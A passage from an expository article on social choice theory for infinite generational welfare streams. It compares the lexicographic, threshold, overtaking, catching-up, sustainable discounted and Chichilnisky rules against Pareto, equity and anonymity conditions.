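With only two utility levels, the threshold order is the same as the plain lexicographic order. If Y = {0, 1}, the code has a single row, with 1 for each generation that has 0 and 0 for each generation that has 1, so comparing the rows is the same as comparing the streams. The order therefore ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...). Strong Equity does not prevent this ranking, because it applies only to pairs of streams that involve four different levels.

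Finite anonymity fails for every non-constant stream, since each has a finite rearrangement with which it does not tie. If generations i and j have different levels, with i the earlier, then exchanging their levels gives a stream whose code first differs from the original's at the lower of the two levels, and the first generation at which they differ is i. The stream that gives i the higher level is better.

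Debreu's argument also shows that the threshold order has no social welfare function once there are three levels, say 0, 1 and 2. Each set of generations that leaves at least one out defines two streams. Both give 0 to the set's members, but one gives 1 to everyone else and the other gives 2. The order ranks streams with different sets by level 0 alone, so each of the uncountably many sets would need its own interval of numbers.

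In 2014 Dubey and Tapan Mitra concluded that any order satisfying Hammond Equity and strong Pareto is non-constructive. Dubey and Laguzzi point out that the threshold order is a counterexample on every well-ordered domain, including all finite ones. The earlier work had suggested that explicit orders exist on the same domains as social welfare functions. No social welfare function combines Hammond Equity with strong Pareto when there are more than three welfare levels, but this is little evidence that no explicit order does.

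### Levels that descend forever

The threshold order has no starting point if Y has no lowest level. For example, if the levels are ..., −3, −2, −1, the codes of (−1, −3, −5, ...) and (−2, −4, −6, ...) differ at levels −2, −4, −6 and so on, so there is no lowest level at which they differ. The rule does not rank the two streams, although every generation has more in the first.

The same gap appears if welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. The rule still ranks two streams that together use only finitely many levels, because unused levels do not affect the comparison. But two streams drawn uniformly at random almost certainly differ at levels arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no lowest level at which they differ and the rule cannot rank them.

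No code can fill this gap. If Y contains an infinite descending sequence of levels, Dubey and Laguzzi show that any social welfare order satisfying Strong Equity and monotonicity (a stream in which no generation has less is at least as good) yields a non-Ramsey collection. Their proof adapts Lauwers's, replacing anonymity with Strong Equity.

With the negative integers as levels, the construction divides the generations into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Everyone in block 1 gets −2 or −3, everyone in block 2 gets −4 or −5, everyone in block 3 gets −6 or −7, and so on. Each block is poorer than the ones before it and contains more generations than all of them combined.

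Moving the higher level from block 1 to block 2 changes (−2, −5, −5, ...) to (−3, −4, −4, ...). By Strong Equity, generation 2's gain outweighs generation 1's loss, since −2 > −3 > −4 > −5, and by monotonicity, generation 3's gain preserves the improvement. By the same reasoning, a gain to one later block outweighs losses to any finite number of earlier blocks, because for each generation that loses, a different, poorer generation in the later block gains.

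We now build S₁ and S₂ from an infinite set S = {n₁, n₂, n₃, ...} as in Lauwers's proof, except that the members of S are block numbers instead of generation numbers. We give a block the higher level if the generation with the same number would be well off in Lauwers's proof. As before, S is red if S₂ is strictly better than S₁, and blue otherwise.

- If S is red, deleting n₁ gives a blue set, for the same reason as in Lauwers's proof.
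- If S is blue, keep only n₂, n₃, n₆, n₇, n₁₀, n₁₁ and so on. The new second stream lacks the first run of S₁ but gains infinitely many later blocks, so it is better than S₁. The new first stream only loses blocks from S₂. The new set is therefore red.

The collection of red sets is therefore non-Ramsey. Any set of real numbers that is not well-ordered contains an infinite descending sequence, so the two results together cover every Y. An explicit order satisfying Strong Equity and strong Pareto exists if and only if Y is well-ordered. *On Construction of Social Welfare Orders Satisfying Hammond Equity and Weak Pareto* (Dubey 2016) shows that the same is true for the two conditions in its title. The lexicographic order is explicit for any Y.

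The proof for Pigou–Dalton needs a further assumption, because the poorer generation must gain exactly what the richer one loses. Dubey and Laguzzi assume that there are infinitely many pairs of utility levels, each pair entirely below the one before, with the same gap between the two levels in every pair. The negative integers contain such pairs, but no bounded set does.

### Strong Equity without Pareto

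Dropping Pareto altogether shows how far apart having a number and having a rule can be. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a social welfare function satisfying Strong Equity exists if and only if Y is countable. For seven levels a < b < c < d < e < f < g they even give an explicit one. Generation n adds

- 1/5ⁿ to the total if it has a or g,
- 1/3ⁿ if it has b or f,
- 1/2ⁿ if it has c, d or e.

A transfer that counts as an improvement under Strong Equity moves both generations towards the middle, so neither generation's contribution falls. The transfer involves four different utility levels and the middle group has only three, so at least one contribution rises.

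The method used for seven levels fails with eight, where any social welfare function satisfying Strong Equity yields a non-Ramsey collection. The threshold order, however, is explicit and satisfies Strong Equity on those eight levels. The seven-level formula also has an absurd consequence because it rewards only moderation. The total is 1/4 if every generation has the highest level, but 1 if every generation has c.

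Explicit orders can satisfy Strong Equity without monotonicity on some domains where the threshold order is undefined. On the negative integers, one can compare streams level by level from the top and, at the first level where they differ, prefer the stream in which the first generation to differ is below that level. This order favours transfers from rich to poor, but only by counting high welfare against a stream. This is why the obstruction above needs monotonicity. If Y contains a set ordered like the integers, however, Strong Equity yields a non-Ramsey collection even without monotonicity.

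### Looking at the distant future first

The threshold order still ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...), which is perhaps the hardest ranking to accept. A simple way to reverse it is to compare the limits inferior of two bounded streams first and use the lexicographic order only when they are equal. This rule illustrates what one can build from standard parts and is not a serious candidate for policy.

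Dubey and Laguzzi note that the limit inferior alone is an explicit social welfare function. It rises whenever every generation gains at least some fixed amount. It also satisfies Hammond Equity, but only because changing the utilities of finitely many generations does not affect it. The lexicographic tie-breaker restores strong Pareto, because raising some generations' utilities and lowering none cannot reduce the limit inferior. If the limit inferior stays the same, the improved stream wins the tie because it is higher at the first generation where the two streams differ.

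The table compares four complete rules on six pairs of streams. The threshold order uses whole-number levels from 0 to 5.

| Stream A | Stream B | Lexicographic order | Asheim and Zuber | Threshold order | Limit inferior first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) | (4, 2, 3, 3, ...) | A | B | B | A |
| (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) | (4, 2, 2, 2, ...) | A | B | B | B |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | A | B | A | B |
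| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) | A | A | A | B |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) | A | tie | A | A |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) | A | tie | A | A |

A rule that compares the limit inferior first satisfies Hammond Equity for the Future, because raising all later generations to a higher common level raises the limit inferior. Generation 1's sacrifice cannot outweigh this increase, so the rule ranks the new sequence higher even if generation 1 ends up worst off, as in the fourth row. But the rule fails Hammond Equity, because a transfer between two generations leaves the limit inferior unchanged and the tie-breaker decides the ranking, as in the first row.

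The far future now affects the ranking, but in some comparisons it counts for far too much. Any permanent gain, however small, outweighs losses to any finite number of generations, so a thousand generations at 0 followed by 1.01 forever rank above 1 forever. The rule also measures the far future only by its lowest recurring level. If everybody has 100 except generations 10, 100, 1000 and so on, who have 1, the limit inferior is 1, so the rule ranks this stream below one in which everybody has 1.01.

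The rule also violates independence. Suppose x gives 2 to every odd-numbered generation, y gives 3 to generation 1 and 1 to all later odd-numbered generations, and both give every even-numbered generation the same level. If that level is 5, x is better because its limit inferior is 2 and y's is 1. If it is 0, both limits inferior are 0, and y is better because it gives generation 1 more.

Comparing limits inferior before applying the lexicographic order makes no difference for random streams. If coin tosses or uniform draws between 0 and 1 determine each generation's welfare, both streams have a limit inferior of 0 with probability 1, so the lexicographic order still decides the ranking.

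On a well-ordered domain, the threshold order could serve as the tie-breaker instead. The combined rule satisfies strong Pareto, Strong Equity and Hammond Equity for the Future, and it ranks (0, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 0, 0, ...). However, both versions of the rule violate finite anonymity at every non-constant stream. A finite rearrangement never changes the limit inferior, so the ranking of a stream and its rearrangement always depends on the tie-breaker, and neither tie-breaker ranks two different streams as equally good.

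## What do the alternatives to it give up?

Every explicit alternative to the lexicographic order gives up completeness, strong Pareto or finite anonymity, because no explicit rule has all three. The lexicographic order ranks the stream a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) because generation 1 has more in a. Some other rules also rank a higher, some rank the two equally, and some don't rank them.

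### Rules that leave some pairs unranked

Svensson built his order from the **Suppes–Sen principle**, the rearrangement rule. The principle does not rank a against b, because infinitely many generations still do better in b after any finite rearrangement of a.

In 2007 Basu and Mitra proposed a **utilitarian criterion** that can also weigh one generation's loss against another's gain. Under this criterion, x is at least as good as y if there is a generation T such that the first T generations have at least as high a total in x, and every later generation has at least as much in x. A smaller version of an example from Lauwers shows how these rules differ:

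- x = (3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, ...)
- y = (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, ...)
- z = (1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, ...)

The utilities of the first four generations add up to 12 in x and to 14 in both y and z, so the utilitarian criterion ties y with z and puts both above x. The infinite version of leximin ranks x first and z last. Suppes–Sen does not rank any of the three pairs.

The utilitarian criterion is neutral about dates but very demanding. It ranks (0, 1.01, 1.01, ...) above (1000, 1, 1, ...), because gains of 0.01 to 100,000 later generations add up to generation 1's loss. It does not rank a against b, since later generations never agree on which is better. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010) gives a pair for which this lack of a ranking is harder to defend, (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...). The first sequence has the higher total, 2 against 1, but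 every generation after generation 1 does better in the second, so the criterion cannot rank them.

**Overtaking** compares running totals instead. It ranks x above y if x's total is always higher from some generation onwards, and ties them if the totals are always equal from some generation onwards. **Catching up** is more permissive, ranking x at least as good as y if x's total is never lower from some generation onwards. Both rank the first stream in the last example higher. They differ on the test case, where a's total is 1 higher at odd horizons and equal at even ones. Catching up ranks a higher, while overtaking leaves the pair unranked. These definitions follow Goodman and Lederman; some economists use "overtaking" to mean catching up.

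### Does the order of the list matter?

Overtaking treats any two generations alike, but its rankings still depend on the order in which we count them. Asheim and colleagues compare x = (1.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Overtaking ranks x above y in the original order, but y above x when we list the same generations in the order 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8, 5 and so on.

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
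|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x's lead, original order | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x's lead, new order | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the original order x is ahead at every horizon, and in the new order y is. Generations do come in a sequence, but Asheim and colleagues point out that the people within a generation do not. Suppose two people live in each period and each entry in a stream is one person's welfare. Catching up then ranks a above b or b above a depending on which of two contemporaries we list first.

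If the ranking is transitive, calling a and b equally good also means giving up strong Pareto or stationarity. Lauwers discusses **fixed-step anonymity**, which allows infinite rearrangements within blocks of a fixed length, such as swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. It ties a with b and is compatible with strong Pareto if stationarity is dropped. The stream b is a with a 0 in front. If a ties with b, stationarity lets us put another 0 in front of both, so b ties with (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By transitivity a ties with that stream too, which violates strong Pareto because generation 1 does better in a and nobody does worse.

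Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, keep stationarity and prefer a. The lexicographic order is the limit of discounted utility as the discount factor δ approaches 0, and they take the limit at the other end. Under their rule, x is at least as good as y if the discounted sum of the differences x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂, ... has a limit inferior of at least 0 as δ approaches 1. For a and b the sum is

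1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ),

which approaches 1/2, so a is better. Jonsson and Voorneveld interpret the 1/2 as the price of delay. Postponing a stream by one generation leaves society equally well off if the extra generation at the front receives the stream's long-run average, so (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with a. Their rule ranks every pair that the utilitarian criterion, overtaking or catching up ranks, and some others, but it is still incomplete.

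Goodman and Lederman, by contrast, use no sequence. Their relation, the **sum preorder**, adds up the differences between x and y over all people. It ranks x at least as high as y if, whatever the order of addition, the sum is at least 0 or is plus infinity. If welfare is always 0 or 1, this means that only finitely many people do better in y, and at least as many do better in x. The relation leaves a and b unranked, as must any rule that satisfies strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, for the reasons given for Askell's result.

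They prove that no rule satisfying those two conditions can compare any pair of 0–1 streams that the sum preorder leaves unranked. When streams can have more than two utility levels, the result also requires Quasi-Independence, the condition that mixing both streams with a third in the same proportions preserves their ranking. Without it, a rule can also rank (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) because each winner gains twice as much as each loser loses. Quasi-Independence also rules out some kinds of concern for equality, so someone who rejects it might be able to compare more pairs. The proof covers only streams that each have finitely many different levels. When a stream can have infinitely many, the sum preorder is no longer the largest relation that satisfies the conditions.

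Goodman and Lederman leave open what proportion of pairs their relation ranks. It has probability 0 of ranking two streams of fair coin tosses, because with probability 1 each stream is better than the other for infinitely many people. The catching-up criterion also has probability 0 of ranking them, because the difference between the running totals is a random walk with steps of −1, 0 and 1, which changes sign infinitely often with probability 1.

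### Functions that ignore some gains

The minimum and the limit inferior each rank streams by a single number and treat all generations alike. Both are explicit, and both tie a with b at 0. Their weakness is that most gains don't affect them. Following an example of Lauwers's, suppose one stream gives 0 to every hundredth generation and 1 to the rest, and another gives 1 to every hundredth generation and 0 to the rest. Both rules tie the two streams.

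If there are only finitely many welfare levels, an anonymous function can distinguish them. Petri's function from 2019 is the limit inferior of the running averages:

W(x) = lim inf (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ)/n

The long-run average is 0.99 for one stream and 0.01 for the other, and 1/2 for both a and b. With finitely many utility levels, it rises whenever the share of generations that gain eventually stays above some positive number, because each gain has at least a fixed size. With infinitely many levels, the gains can shrink toward 0. For example, the averages of (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) approach 0, so this stream ties with (0, 0, 0, ...).

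Dubey and colleagues studied a weaker demand, **asymptotic density-one Pareto**, which requires a strict preference only when nobody loses and the share of the first n generations that gain approaches 100% as n grows. They proved that on an infinite domain, no anonymous welfare function or explicit anonymous order satisfies even this.

**Almost weak Pareto** demands slightly less, namely a strict preference when nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. In October 2026 Dubey and Laguzzi showed that an anonymous welfare function with this property exists exactly when the domain has no subset ordered like the integers. Their function is explicit. For the levels 1, 2, 3, ... it works as follows:

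1. Count the generations at level 1, then those at level 2, and so on.
2. If a count is infinite, replace all later counts with infinity.
3. Compare two lists of counts at the first place where they differ, and prefer the stream with the smaller count.
4. Turn this ranking into a number by means of a countable set of benchmarks.

Step 3 compares streams lexicographically by welfare level instead of by date. In (1, 3, 4, 5, ...), every generation after the first has one unit more than in (1, 2, 3, 4, ...). Both streams have a minimum of 1 and an infinite limit inferior, so neither rule separates them. The numbers of generations at levels 1, 2, 3, 4, ... are 1, 0, 1, 1, ... in the first stream and 1, 1, 1, 1, ... in the second, so the new function ranks the first stream higher.

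| If nobody loses, a stream must rank strictly higher when | An anonymous welfare function exists if |
|---|---|
| one generation gains (strong Pareto) | there is only one welfare level |
| infinitely many gain (intermediate Pareto) | there is only one welfare level |
| the share that gain approaches 100% (asymptotic density-one Pareto) | Y is finite |
| all but finitely many gain (almost weak Pareto) | Y has no subset ordered like the integers |
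| everyone gains (weak Pareto) | Y has no subset ordered like the integers |

When utilities are whole numbers, an anonymous function can respect gains that miss only finitely many generations, but not every gain that misses a vanishing share of them. In every row, explicit anonymous orders exist on the same domains as anonymous functions, so a planner who insists on anonymity gains nothing by settling for an order that no function represents.

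### Functions that favour some generations but allow trade-offs

Discounted utility already allows trade-offs, and economists have modified it in two ways to reduce its remaining bias.

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, build on Hammond Equity for the Future, the principle that favours a sacrifice by a generation that remains better off than everyone after it. The best-known member of their class is **sustainable discounted utility**. In its simplest form, with a discount factor of 0.9, the value S of a stream is

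- 0.1 x₁ + 0.9 S(x₂, x₃, ...) if x₁ is at most S(x₂, x₃, ...), and
- S(x₂, x₃, ...) otherwise.

A generation that is better off than its future thus gets no weight. S is defined in terms of itself, but one can compute it by starting from the ordinary discounted value and applying the two cases repeatedly. The value never rises from one round to the next, so it approaches a limit, which makes the rule explicit.

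With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary discounting ranks (5, 1, 1, ...) above (4, 1.1, 1.1, ...). Sustainable discounting with the same factor values them at 1 and 1.1, so it favors the second stream, in which the first generation gives up 1 and every later generation gains 0.1. It still protects a poor first generation, since it values (0, 1.1, 1.1, ...) at 0.99 and ranks it below (1, 1, 1, ...), which has a value of 1.

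The rule also allows the welfare of distant generations to affect trade-offs between earlier ones. Lauwers reports an example of Asheim's:

| Stream | Followed by 1 forever | Followed by 0.25 forever |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.75, ...) | 0.8775 | 0.225 |
| (0.25, 0.25, ...) | 0.8575 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses because 0.75 is one of the lowest levels in the first column and the highest in the second. Koopmans's independence condition forbids such reversals, and Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden consider that part of the condition ethically questionable.

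The rule gives up strong Pareto. It ties (1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 0, ...) because it ignores generation 1's utility when that generation is better off than its future. It also gives the streams a and b a value of 0, because its first case makes S(b) equal to 0.9 S(a) and its second makes S(a) equal to S(b), which is possible only if both are 0. The rule violates finite anonymity as well. It gives (1, 0, 2, 2, ...) a value of 1.72, but swapping the first two generations to get (0, 1, 2, 2, ...) lowers the value to 1.71.

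Chichilnisky instead adds a long-term term to a weighted sum:

C(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + ... + φ(x)

The weights λ are positive and have a finite sum, and φ depends only on the stream's long-run behaviour. If the stream converges, φ is proportional to its limit. In the earlier forest example, preservation gives every generation 0.25, while exhausting the forest has a discounted value of at most 0.3025 and a limit of 0. Preservation ranks higher if φ gets more than about 17% of the total weight.

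The formula violates stationarity. Suppose it gives half the weight to discounted utility, with a discount factor of 0.9, and half to the limit. Then (1, 0, 0, ...) scores 0.05 and beats (0, 0.05, 0.05, ...), which scores 0.0475. With an extra 0 in front of both, the scores are 0.045 and 0.04525, so the second stream wins. A society following this rule would plan for the second stream one generation ahead, then switch to the first when the time came.

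The long-term term φ cannot be written down explicitly for all bounded streams, even though it is continuous and additive. Additivity requires φ(a) and φ(b) to add up to φ(1, 1, 1, ...), but the conditions don't determine how to divide this value between them. One standard construction uses a free ultrafilter, and gives the whole value to a if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd numbers and to b if it contains the set of even numbers. Lauwers proved that no term meeting these conditions is constructible. He suggests either restricting the rule to streams whose long-run behaviour is well defined or replacing φ with the limit inferior. The limit inferior is explicit on all bounded streams but not additive, since it is 0 for both a and b and 1 for their sum.

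### The rules side by side

| Rule | Complete | Explicit | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | yes | yes | yes | no | a |
| Discounted utility | yes | yes | yes | no | a |
| Chichilnisky, with φ | yes | no | yes | no | depends on φ |
| Chichilnisky, with limit inferior | yes | yes | yes | no | a |
| Sustainable discounted utility | yes | yes | no | no | tie |
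| Minimum (whole-number levels from 0) | yes | yes | no | yes | tie |
| Limit inferior (bounded streams) | yes | yes | no | yes | tie |
| Long-run average (finite Y) | yes | yes | no | yes | tie |
| Dubey and Laguzzi's function | yes | yes | no | yes | tie |
| Suppes–Sen principle | no | yes | yes | yes | unranked |
| Utilitarian criterion | no | yes | yes | yes | unranked |
| Overtaking | no | yes | yes | yes | unranked |
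| Catching up | no | yes | yes | yes | a |
| Limit of discounting as δ approaches 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | a |
| Goodman and Lederman's sum preorder | no | yes | yes | yes | unranked |
| Svensson's order | yes | no | yes | yes | not determined |

### Is an incomplete ranking good enough?

Lauwers would give up completeness. He argues that how to weigh the distant future is a normative question, so the debate should be limited to criteria that somebody can write down, and that incompleteness is "a consequence of an unbiased position". An incomplete ranking can be enough to make a decision. In the forest example, the utilitarian criterion ranks preservation above every plan that exhausts the forest, although it leaves many other pairs unranked. Asheim and colleagues note that incomplete rules may narrow a set of feasible streams to a few candidates.

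However, a planner must still choose between unranked streams. Dubey and colleagues observe that policymakers can manage with pairwise rankings as long as they can put them into practice, but with an unranked pair there is no ranking to apply. Treating unranked pairs as ties can also leave the planner with a worse stream. Under the sum preorder, a is unranked against b, and b against (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). A planner who switches freely between unranked streams could go from a to b and then to the third stream, which is worse than a for generation 1 and better for nobody. To avoid this, the planner has to remember the options already turned down.

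Another response is to use two steps. Lauwers suggests a strongly anonymous function for the first step and a further criterion to choose among the streams it ranks highest. One could also apply an incomplete rule first and let the lexicographic order settle whatever remains. Take the utilitarian criterion and three streams:

- A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- C = (0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is the same as A from generation 4 onwards.

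The criterion does not rank A against B or B against C, so the lexicographic order applies, and it ranks A above B and B above C. But the criterion ranks C above A, because the first three generations have a total of 3 in C and 2 in A. The combined rule is explicit, ranks every pair, and satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so by the theorems of Zame and Lauwers it could not also be transitive.

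For a single decision, the planner can still eliminate every stream that the criterion ranks below another available one, then choose lexicographically from the rest. When A, B and C are all available, the planner eliminates A because the criterion ranks it below C, and then picks B. Without C, the planner picks A. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is available, even though the planner doesn't pick C.
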